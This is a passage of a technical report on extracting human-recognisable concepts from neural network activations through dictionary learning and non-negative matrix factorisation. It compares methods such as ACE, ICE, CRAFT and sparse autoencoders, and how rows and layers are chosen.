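# Extracting concepts from neural network activations with dictionary learning and non-negative matrix factorisation

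## Activations, concepts and matrix factorisation

Concept extraction is a family of methods for describing what happens inside a trained neural network in terms that people might recognise, such as stripes, a wheel or a dog's ear. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers. The methods rewrite these lists as sums of recurring patterns, each of which is a candidate concept. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list, but researchers have also applied the methods to language models.

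*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what the factorisation produces. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". A conventional heatmap marks the regions of the picture that influenced this answer, but doesn't show what the network detected in them. The factorisation pointed to two unnamed patterns, which Fel and colleagues labelled "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in photographs of people with shovels, who are often clearing snow from a driveway.

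### Layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. A layer's activation for an input is the list it computes, a vector with p entries, one for each neuron.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, add a spatial layout. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, describe the output of a convolutional layer as a block of height × width × channels. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of the image and has its own vector of channel values, often 256 or 512 of them in deep layers. Stacking such vectors as rows gives a matrix A with n rows and p columns. A row can represent a whole image, a region cut from it, or a single grid position. Stacking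 discards the spatial arrangement, so shuffling the rows does not affect the result of the factorisation.

Many networks apply the rectified linear function, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), to each weighted sum. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so A has no negative entries after a ReLU, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can be applied to it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explicitly assumes that A is non-negative and notes that any other activation function with non-negative outputs would also work.

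Researchers can split the network at the chosen layer into a part h, which turns an input x into its activation a = h(x), and a part g, which turns the activation into the output. The whole network is then g(h(x)). This lets researchers alter a, run only g, and see how the output changes.

### Why single neurons make poor concepts

Concepts can sometimes be found by reading off one per neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and apparently to little else. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare.

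One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of p dimensions has at most p mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with p. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

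The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why rarity matters. A single number stores two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), as the first minus the second. A positive value means that only the first feature is present, and a negative value means that only the second is. If both are present, the stored number is 0, and a ReLU readout wrongly gives 0 for both. If each feature occurs independently in a fraction q of inputs, this mistake happens in a fraction q² of them, and the readout accounts for 1 − q/(1 − q) of each feature's variance. When q is 1%, that is about 99%. The best purely linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

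It is uncertain how far this carries over to large trained networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence for superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. Random initialisation can also produce polysemantic neurons, even in a layer with more than enough neurons for its features. In all these cases it makes sense to look for directions instead of neurons, but p directions are enough to undo a rotation, whereas superposition requires more than p.

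### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature present, with the weights given by the features' strengths, though the features themselves can be complicated functions of the image. Nobody has shown that every concept takes this form, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent days of the week and months on circles, which no single direction captures.

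Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to find the direction of a concept chosen in advance. For "striped", the method takes images of striped things and a set of random images, computes the activations of both at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary in activation space is flat, and the vector perpendicular to it is the "concept activation vector", or concept vector for short. About 30 images from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments.

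Even a classifier trained on an arbitrary set of images yields a vector, and one can't tell from the vector alone that it is meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the output was consistent across the runs.

A harder problem is that these methods can only test concepts somebody has already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) raised this objection and proposed ACE, a method that finds concepts without labels. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and treats each group as a concept. An analyst listing concepts to test for "basketball" might well have left out the players' jerseys, but when applied to the classifier Inception-V3, ACE ranked them,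 not the ball, as the most important concept for that class. The researchers then inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

### One equation, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and its successors all solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning:

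A ≈ UVᵀ

Here A is the n × p matrix of activations. V is the dictionary, a p × k matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, also called atoms. U is an n × k matrix of coefficients, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of concept vector j in the reconstruction of activation i. The aim is to choose U and V to minimise the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of UVᵀ. A concept vector together with its coefficients is called an extracted feature, a neutral name used until someone has shown that the feature matches a human concept.

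In a made-up example with three channels, the two concept vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The activation (4, 3, 3) is exactly twice the first vector plus the second, so its row of U is (2, 1).

Minimising the reconstruction error alone does not determine a unique factorisation. For any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing U by UR and Vᵀ by R⁻¹Vᵀ leaves the product unchanged but can completely change the supposed concepts. Each method therefore constrains U and V to select among the possible factorisations.

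| Method | Constraint | What one activation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One concept, at a fixed strength |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I: concept vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular | A mix of nearly all concepts, some with negative coefficients |
| NMF | No negative entries in U or V | A sum of several concepts, with nothing subtracted |
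| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A), where ψ is a neural network; at most K non-zero coefficients per activation | A sum of a few concepts, usually from a large dictionary |

K-means represents the activation (4, 3, 3) by its nearest concept vector, (2, 0, 1), and discards the other concept it contains. This makes the description very simple, but an image with both a wheel and a window counts as only one of them.

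PCA, at the opposite end, reconstructs the activations at least as accurately as any other choice of U and V for a given k. But it picks the directions along which the activations vary most, so it can miss a pattern present in every image, such as the dog's head in a set of dog photographs. Collins and colleagues add that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, which makes a single component hard to interpret. The reconstruction can also contain negative values, which a layer ending in a ReLU never produces.

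NMF can only add concepts together, which favours vectors that behave like parts of a whole. These vectors need not be perpendicular, which Fel and colleagues consider an advantage if features are in superposition. But two vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so NMF cannot recover the opposite pairs or the pentagon of the toy models.

The same paper measured how the constraints affect the factorisation of activations from the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, averaging over ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. The share of coefficients equal to zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means. The paper also repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and scored how much the concept vectors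 changed. The score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means, where lower means more stable. NMF was therefore almost as accurate as PCA and much more stable, which is a fair case for using it, although even PCA left a relative error of more than half. The comparison did not include sparse autoencoders.

Collins and colleagues applied NMF to the activations of a pre-trained network in 2018, as Deep Feature Factorization, and believed they were the first to do so. Olah and colleagues used it the same year in an interactive display of a classifier's layers. ACE, in 2019, used clustering. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation and called the result ICE. Multiplying U and Vᵀ gives an approximate activation, so they could measure how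 much an explanation had lost, which ACE did not allow. CRAFT, in 2022, kept NMF and added a way to split concepts into sub-concepts and a new estimate of their importance. From 2023, sparse autoencoders became the main method in much of the field, first for language models, where Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues introduced them, and then for large vision models.

Collins and colleagues write this same product as HW, Zhang and colleagues as SP, and Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, as ZD. The left-hand matrix always holds the coefficients (U) and the right-hand one the concept vectors (Vᵀ). Rocchi and colleagues also list ICE under PCA's constraint, which can mislead because Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and NMF within ICE and recommended NMF.

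### Rebuilding, relying on and understanding a concept

People ask whether the factorisation reconstructs the activation, whether the network relies on the extracted feature to compute its output, and whether a person can tell what the feature represents. The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no.

A small reconstruction error does not show that every concept in the dictionary matters to the classifier's prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. A "grass" concept may be needed to reconstruct the activation, even though the classifier would recognise the dog just as well without it. A small error also does not identify a unique dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites findings that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different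 random starting points, can return very different concepts.

A more demanding check is fidelity, which is measured by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running the rest of the network, g, and comparing the output with the original one. This shows whether the dictionary as a whole preserves the information the network needs. To find out which concepts matter, one also has to change their coefficients and measure how the output changes.

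The method that best preserves a classifier's predictions does not always produce the concepts that people find easiest to understand. Zhang and colleagues found that PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind and k-means last, but NMF gave the most interpretable concepts in their experiments with human participants. A network can also rely on a feature that no one has a word for. Elhage and colleagues give the hypothetical example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, discovering a chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand.

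Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. This is more misleading than the opposite case, because a convincing description makes the feature look like a finding. They also report a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders whose concept vectors barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

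## Choosing the images and cutting them into regions

Before factorising, researchers have to decide what each row of A describes. Factorisation finds patterns that recur across rows, so this decision limits which concepts it can find. If each row describes a whole photograph of a police van, nearly every row contains both a van and the road under it, and the data provides no basis for separating them. Cutting the photographs into small regions puts tyres in some rows and asphalt in others, so each can become a separate concept.

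### Which images

Most methods for image classifiers explain one class at a time. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and Zhang and colleagues ran ICE separately on each of the 1,000 classes. Features that recur across images of one class are likely to be part of the object or its usual surroundings. But the resulting concept vectors are specific to that class. Running the method on "police van" and "ambulance" may produce two vectors for wheels, and someone then has to work out whether they represent the same concept.

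A mixed set of images avoids this but usually needs a much larger dictionary. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) drew 100 million rows from all of ImageNet and learned 16,384 concept vectors from them. By contrast, Collins and colleagues found matching parts of a monument in just five photographs.

To explain a single class, CRAFT uses the images that the classifier assigns to that class, whether or not people labelled them that way. Fel and colleagues argue that the aim is to understand the model, not how people labelled the data, and that using only correctly classified images would hide biases and failures. Choosing images by their labels would leave out a picture like that of the astronaut classified as a "shovel", which CRAFT includes.

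The rule leaves out images of an object that the classifier fails to recognise. If the classifier labels a photograph of a shovel as a broom, that photograph is not included in the "shovel" set, so anyone who wants to know why the classifier misses some shovels has to collect those images separately.

### Three kinds of row

Suppose we pass 100 images through a ResNet50 whose last feature map (the output of its final convolutional layer) has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels. ACE, ICE and CRAFT would turn these images into quite different matrices.

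| Method | One row of A | Rows for 100 images | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | One segment, enlarged to a full-sized input | 14,500 (145 segments per image) | 14,500 |
| ICE, Deep Feature Factorization | One position of the feature map | 4,900 (49 positions per image) | 100 |
| CRAFT | One random crop, enlarged to a full-sized input | 1,000 (with, say, ten crops per image) | 1,000 |

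For ICE and Deep Feature Factorization, A has 2,048 columns, one for each channel value at a position. A segment or a crop produces a 7 by 7 map, and averaging that map over its 49 positions also gives 2,048 columns.

### Segments

ACE first divides each image into segments using SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It does this three times per image, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the larger segments can capture objects and the smaller ones parts and textures. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments. ACE cuts out each segment, fills the space around it with a uniform grey, and resizes the result to the classifier's input size without preserving its proportions. The classifier then processes each segment as a separate image, and ACE records the activations at a late layer.

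K-means sorts these activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or 14%, survive. It also removes whole clusters that are too rare or too small. With 50 images, a cluster stays if its segments come from more than 25 of them, or if it has more than 100 segments. A cluster with more than 50 segments also stays if they come from at least 13 images. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since afterwards none has more than 40 segments.)

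These rules exist because one lawn in one photograph can yield dozens of similar segments, which form a tight cluster even though grass has nothing to do with the class. The rules remove such clusters, but they don't remove background that appears in most photographs of the class. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so the rules keep it as a concept, and only the later measurement of importance showed that the classifier barely relied on it.

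ACE's segments tend to follow visible boundaries, so people can often name the pieces that make up a concept. Because it uses three scales and resizes the segments, ACE could put two car windows in the same concept even though one was twice as large as the other. It also returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts, though people would probably group them together. Zhang and colleagues object that ACE loses information and cannot measure the loss. Discarding segments adds to this loss.

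### What filling and stretching do to an activation

The network never processed isolated, stretched segments during training. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) notes that resizing distorts a segment's shape and discards its size relative to the rest of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate such changes, though they found it worked well enough in practice.

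The grey filling is a more serious problem, because a convolutional network processes any fill colour as part of the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. When half of each image was hidden, a ResNet-50 classified a large share of them as a few unrelated things, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Its predictions already had little to do with the picture when a quarter of the image was black.

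Changing the colour does not solve this. Jain and colleagues also tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image to find out which parts matter for the prediction. For the ResNet-50, the parts ranked most important agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen parts would have.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced part of the damage to the border of the hidden area. When they set a central square to zero at every layer, activations were unusually high along its top edge. They suspect that the abrupt change activates edge-detecting filters. The shape of a mask matters as well as its colour, since they also found that hiding scattered squares reduced accuracy faster than hiding the most informative regions first, probably because scattered squares look like a maze.

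These figures do not apply directly to ACE, which adds grey only between a segment's outline and the rectangle around it. A thin diagonal leg leaves much more grey than a compact wheel. ACE could put two segments in the same cluster because they have similar outlines or similar amounts of grey, regardless of what they depict. The experiments make this plausible, but they do not show how many of ACE's clusters formed this way.

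Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, passes the segment's outline through the network along with the image. At each layer, they keep the outputs that depend on at least one visible pixel and set the rest to zero. Before applying each filter, they extend the visible area by a margin as wide as the filter and fill each new cell with the average of its neighbours. A ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when random squares hid half of the image. Retraining the network on masked images also reduces the bias, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network instead of the original.

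The margin is a problem for small segments. The first filter of a ResNet50 is 7 pixels wide, and Grobrügge and colleagues argue that a margin of this width can smooth away the shape of a car tyre, for example. They therefore let the first layer process the real surroundings and begin masking after it. They also shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, because a background segment would otherwise reveal the outline of the missing object. *ConEx* (2026) instead applies the invented margin at the first layer only. Either some real surroundings or some invented pixels therefore affect the activation, and it is not obvious which is worse.

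*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) runs each segment through the network separately, with everything around it set to zero. This excludes the surrounding context but risks introducing artefacts. The paper rejects the alternative of running the intact photograph and taking the part of the feature map under the segment, because the activations there already mix in information from outside the segment.

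### Positions of the feature map

ICE and Deep Feature Factorization instead run each photograph through the network once, unaltered, and turn every position of the feature map into a row of the matrix. This gives the network the kind of input it was trained on and avoids the need to choose a fill colour. It also makes a concept easy to locate, because its 49 coefficients for an image form a heat map when put back in their places on the grid.

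A small set of images can be enough, because each image contributes many rows. With a 7 by 7 map, five images give 245 rows. However, rows from the same image are far from independent. Each set that Collins and colleagues used also showed the same objects photographed on a single occasion, which is an easier test than five unrelated images would be.

The heat maps are coarse. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 positions corresponds to a square of 32 by 32, which can contain an eye, an ear and some of the wall behind them. Collins and colleagues describe their heat maps as blobs that do not quite line up with the object, and they needed a separate step to sharpen the maps. Grobrügge and colleagues similarly criticise a related method for its block-like regions.

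Heat maps can mislead because of the receptive field, the area of the input that can influence a given position in a feature map. In a ResNet50, the filter sizes and strides give the last feature map a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, so a position can depend on the entire photograph. Some pixels have more influence than others, but the heat map shows only where the position lies on the grid, and the evidence may come from elsewhere in the image. For example, a highlighted square of grass may be activated partly by the dog standing next to it.

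Background gets no special treatment either. Each position is one row, so a sky that fills half of the photograph accounts for half of its rows, while an eye may account for only one. Collins and colleagues note that a factorisation limited to one concept may return the background instead of the object.

### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues raise a different objection to ICE. They write that it works at the level of convolutional kernels and so finds localised concepts, treating "grass" at the bottom of an image as distinct from "grass" at the top.

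ICE's flattening step discards the spatial arrangement of the activations, so it does not tie a concept to a position in the image. No column of A records where on the grid a row came from. If grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom both produce the activation (2, 0, 1), the two rows are identical and can be rebuilt from the same concept vector with the same coefficient. Position would matter if each image were a single row of 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 columns, because grass at the top would then occupy different columns from grass at the bottom, but ICE gives each grid position its own row.

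A concept's activations could also differ depending on where it appears in the image. Grass at the bottom of a photograph tends to surround paws and grass at the top tends to border trees, and a wide receptive field takes in these surroundings as well as the grass. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept vector spatially dependent if it matches the concept's activations better in one location than in another. They showed that such vectors exist by varying where the concept appeared in the example images, for instance using only stripes on the left.

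Their definition uses one activation for each whole image, so the result doesn't settle the question for ICE, whose rows each describe a single position. But they attribute the effect in convolutional networks to receptive fields containing different regions of the input, and that cause applies to single positions too. The criticism is wrong as a description of how ICE works. To show that it is right about ICE's results, one would have to place the same patch of grass at both heights and show that ICE assigns it to different concepts.

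### Random crops

CRAFT takes random crops from the images, enlarges them to the model's input size and averages each crop's feature map over its positions. A crop is a full rectangle of real pixels, so there are no blank areas to fill. Fel and colleagues add that modern classifiers are trained on cropped images, which makes a crop a much more typical input than a segment on a grey background. Random cropping also changes where things appear in the frame, which weakens any link between a concept and its position. For example, grass from the bottom of a photograph can end up at the top of a crop.

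Grobrügge and colleagues observe that enlarging a crop still discards its original scale. Rectangular crops also don't follow the boundaries of objects, so a crop from a picture of a chainsaw may contain the blade, a trouser leg and part of a tree trunk.

How much this matters depends on the factorisation. Suppose that, of the two made-up concept vectors from the previous section, (2, 0, 1) stands for the blade and (0, 3, 1) for the jeans. If half of the positions in a crop show only blade and the other half only jeans, the average is (1, 1.5, 1), the sum of half of each vector. NMF can recover both vectors as long as other crops mix them in different proportions, whereas k-means has to put the crop in a single cluster. But if every crop contained blade and jeans in equal parts, all rows would be multiples of (1, 1.5, 1), and NMF could not separate the two concepts.

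Smaller crops contain fewer objects, but they need more enlargement and show less of what surrounds a part. Averaging over positions dilutes small details, since something present at only one of 49 positions contributes a forty-ninth of its strength to the row. It also discards the concept's location within the crop, which CRAFT has to recover with a separate calculation.

### Patches and tokens

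Vision transformers cut every image into a grid of square patches before the first layer and compute one activation for each patch at each layer. These activations can be used as rows, like those at the positions of a feature map. Beattie and colleagues resized each photograph to give exactly 256 patches, in a grid that fit its proportions, and left out the extra activations that do not belong to any patch. At this size, one hundred images would give 25,600 rows.

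A transformer can run on an incomplete set of patches, so removing patches hides part of an image without painting over it. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, whereas the ResNet-50 had shifted to predicting mazes. One could therefore compute the activation of a single segment by removing all patches outside it. *ConEx* instead runs the model on the whole image and averages the activations, at an intermediate layer, of the patches that overlap the segment. This avoids artefacts, but by that layer each patch has exchanged information with all the others through attention, so the average also reflects what lies outside the segment.

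In language models, tokens take the place of patches. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model computes an activation for each token at each layer, so 100 texts of 500 tokens give 50,000 rows per layer. Tokens don't have to be resized or filled in. Context is still a problem, because in a model that generates text from left to right, a token's activation can depend on everything before it. An extracted feature that is active on the word "bank" may reflect the word itself or an earlier paragraph about rivers, and the token alone isn't enough to tell which.

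## Choosing the layer

After choosing crops, positions or tokens as rows, researchers have to choose the layer at which to record activations. A crop of a wheel produces a different vector at every layer, and a factorisation can only separate two things if their activations differ at the chosen layer. Fel and colleagues considered having to choose the layer in advance one of the most obvious weaknesses of ACE and ICE, because the choice strongly affects which concepts the methods extract.

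### From edges to objects

In a convolutional network, geometry explains part of what changes with depth. Each layer combines neighbouring positions of the layer before it, so the receptive field grows while the grid of positions becomes coarser. ResNet50 has four stages. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the version in the software library torchvision has these sizes:

| End of stage | Positions | Channels | Width of receptive field |
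|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 91 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 267 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 427 pixels |

At the end of the first stage, a position can respond to a colour, an edge or a few stripes, but a wheel 80 pixels across is too wide for its receptive field. By the end of the third stage, the receptive field is wider than the photograph, so a position can respond to a whole object.

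That only limits what a layer can respond to. Kim and colleagues tested what each layer does respond to, using the linear classifiers from which they derived their concept vectors. They trained one for each concept at each layer and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy rose with depth for objects and other abstract concepts, but was high at every layer for colours. In 2017 they took this to confirm older findings that early layers detect simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into more complex ones.

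High accuracy for colour is possible even if the network learned nothing about colour, because colour is already present in the pixels and even an untrained network passes it on. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, the concepts it returned for "chain saw" mostly grouped crops by colour. A colour concept from an early layer may therefore reflect the photographs more than the training.

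Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, later made similar measurements in three image classifiers and three object detectors (networks that also locate the objects they recognise). At each of seven or ten layers, they trained every concept vector 15 times from different starting conditions. They then measured separability, meaning how well the vectors told their concept apart from the other concepts tested, and consistency, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different runs. Both have a maximum of 1. For stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet50, using vectors with one entry per channel, four of the seven layers gave these results:

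| Layer tested | Separability | Consistency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (stage 1) | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Fifth (stage 3) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sixth (stage 4) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Seventh (stage 4) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Separability mostly improved with depth while consistency fell, so their product was highest in the third stage. Consistency may have fallen largely because concept vectors have more entries in deeper stages, from 256 in the first to 2,048 in the fourth, while the number of training images stayed at 80 per concept. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers suspect that having many entries and few examples makes vectors inconsistent.

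The best depth also varied between networks. It was the sixth of seven layers in the classifier EfficientNet-B0, the sixth of ten in the detectors YOLOv5 and SSD, and the ninth of ten in Faster R-CNN. A rule such as "take the layer two thirds of the way through" would have missed the best layer in some of them. These vectors came from labelled examples, so we can't infer from these results how stable NMF would be at the same layers.

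In the same study, Mikriukov and colleagues collected example images of body parts by running ICE, an NMF-based method, on pictures of people at three nearby layers of YOLOv5. They inspected ten concepts from each layer, and several, including heads and legs, appeared at more than one. The rough depth may therefore matter more than the exact layer, at least for parts as distinctive as these.

### The case for the last convolutional layer

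Zhang and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for ICE. After this layer, a ResNet50 only averages each channel over the 49 positions and then uses a linear layer to compute each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Raising a concept's average coefficient by one therefore changes a class score by the same amount in every image, and this amount can be calculated exactly from the network's weights.

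At earlier layers, ReLUs lie between the concept and the score. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(wheel − grass), where "wheel" and "grass" are the coefficients of two concepts. On a road, where "grass" is 0, a stronger "wheel" raises the neuron's output. On a lawn, where "grass" is 5 and "wheel" is 2, a slightly stronger "wheel" leaves the output at 0. The effect of "wheel" therefore depends on the image, and a single weight can only give its average effect.

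Measurements by Mikriukov and colleagues fit this argument. For each of 500 zebra photographs, they calculated whether slightly increasing each of three concepts would raise or lower the output of a ResNet50. At the last convolutional layer, the effect was positive in exactly 500 of the 1,500 cases and negative in the other 1,000, as one would expect if one concept always raised the output and the other two always lowered it. The counts were less regular at the earlier layers.

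The estimates at earlier layers were also noisier. Averaging each estimate over 50 copies of the image with a little random noise added changed the values by 0.6% at the last layer and 20.7% at the first. But the direction of the effect stayed the same in 92% of cases at the first layer, so noise alone is not a reason to avoid early layers.

Zhang and colleagues add that later layers respond to higher-level features, which are more likely to mean something to people. This matters because even an exact weight is of limited use if nobody can tell what the concept is. But Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the last layer is the most suitable, and their experiments used only that layer. Whether the weights are exact also depends on what follows the last convolution. VGG, an older family of classifiers, has several dense layers with ReLUs there, so its weights vary between images even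 at the last convolutional layer.

### Do concepts merge near the output?

Fel and colleagues argue that concepts are hardest to tell apart in the last layers. By its final layer, a classifier has to separate the classes with flat boundaries. They say it is commonly assumed that the network does this by gradually merging the activations of images from the same class. A canopy, a harness and a patch of sky may have different activations halfway through the network, but all three are evidence for "parachute", so the network can score the class without keeping them apart. Fel and colleagues cite Papyan, Han and Donoho's work on neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of each class contract towards a single point late in training.

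If the collapse were complete, every row of A would be the same vector. One concept vector would reconstruct the whole matrix, and factorisation could not produce a second. Real classifiers don't seem to collapse completely. In the comparison of factorisation methods described earlier, NMF left a relative error of 0.57 at the penultimate layer, where complete collapse would have left almost none. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues obtained separate concepts that appeared to be the engine, the blade, a head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

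They illustrate the merging with a diagram but don't measure it. Some concepts plausibly blend near the output, but how many do, and from which layer on, has to be checked for each network. The argument also applies only to networks trained to sort images into classes. Without that training, there is no comparable reason to expect a canopy and a harness to merge.

### Splitting an unclear concept

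CRAFT starts at a late layer and goes back to an earlier one only for the concepts that people can't make out. In the notation of this report, the procedure is as follows:

1. Factorise the activations of the crops at a late layer. Fel and colleagues used 25 concept vectors in all their experiments.
2. Look at the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept and pick a concept, number j, that is hard to understand.
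3. Find the 90th percentile of column j of U and keep the crops above it. Out of 1,000 crops, this leaves the 100 that activate the concept most.
4. Run these crops through the network again, but only up to an earlier layer, and average the activations as before. This gives a new matrix with 100 rows.
5. Factorise the new matrix with NMF. Its concept vectors are the sub-concepts of concept j.

If a sub-concept is still unclear, one can repeat the last four steps at an even earlier layer, building a tree of concepts. Fel and colleagues point out that explaining a class is already such a step. The class score groups images at the output, and the factorisation splits that group at an earlier layer.

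The researcher no longer has to find one layer that suits every concept, but still has to choose the late layer, the earlier layer and the concept to split. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary. If a concept is present in 40% of the crops, three quarters of those crops never reach the second factorisation, and a variant that activates the concept only weakly could be missing altogether. Sub-concepts from an earlier layer also lack the exact weights that made the last layer attractive.

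Fel and colleagues tested the procedure with 73 unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In each trial of an intruder test, a volunteer saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Everyone completed 15 trials with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. A separate task also had 15 trials. In each, the volunteer saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group fit it better.

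| | 36 experts | 37 lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder among sub-concepts | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept for a crop | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 74.95% (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally easy. Both groups found the intruder far more often than they would have by guessing, so even the original concepts were fairly coherent. The gain from splitting them was small, less than one more correct answer per person in 15 trials. It was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only for the lay people, and correcting for testing two groups would lower that threshold to 0.025. The experts' gain was similar in size, though, so their result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that splitting doesn't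 help them.

The preference for sub-concepts looks much stronger, but it is also easier to produce. A sub-concept is a narrower group that already contains the crop, so its other members tend to resemble that crop more closely. Splitting the concept by colour alone might also have produced a preference.

Neither task shows that going back to an earlier layer caused the improvement. Testing this would require factorising the same 10% of crops again at the original layer and comparing the two sets of sub-concepts. If the original layer did equally well, the improvement would come from using fewer and more similar crops, and it would not support the idea that concepts merge near the output.

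### Layers in transformers

Researchers often extract concepts from the intermediate layers of transformers. In a language model, the usual reasoning is that activations in the first layers mostly represent individual tokens, while those in the last layers are tuned to predicting the next token. The most general features, those least tied to a particular word, should then lie in between.

Many vision transformers that classify images determine the class from a single extra activation that doesn't belong to any patch. The patch activations that leave the last layer have no effect on the prediction, so even a poor reconstruction of them would leave it unchanged. Concepts meant to explain the classification through the image's patches therefore have to come from an earlier layer.

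This reason doesn't apply when the aim is to find out what the patch activations represent. Beattie and colleagues worked with DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without class labels, and tested their features on photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each extraction method, they chose the layer whose individual features best predicted these labels. For their sparse autoencoder (SAE), this was the final layer. This result fits the suggestion that merging is a problem of classifiers, but it comes from only one network. The selection rule needs labelled images, and it favours whichever layer best matches the categories that the labellers happened to use.

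Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared layers in two language models: Pythia-1B, which they had fine-tuned to sort news by topic, and GPT-J, fine-tuned to recognise offensive tweets. At every layer, they trained an SAE together with a small classifier that had to reproduce the model's decisions from some of the extracted features. They then measured fidelity as the share of the model's predictions that stayed the same when the layer's activations were reconstructed from those features.

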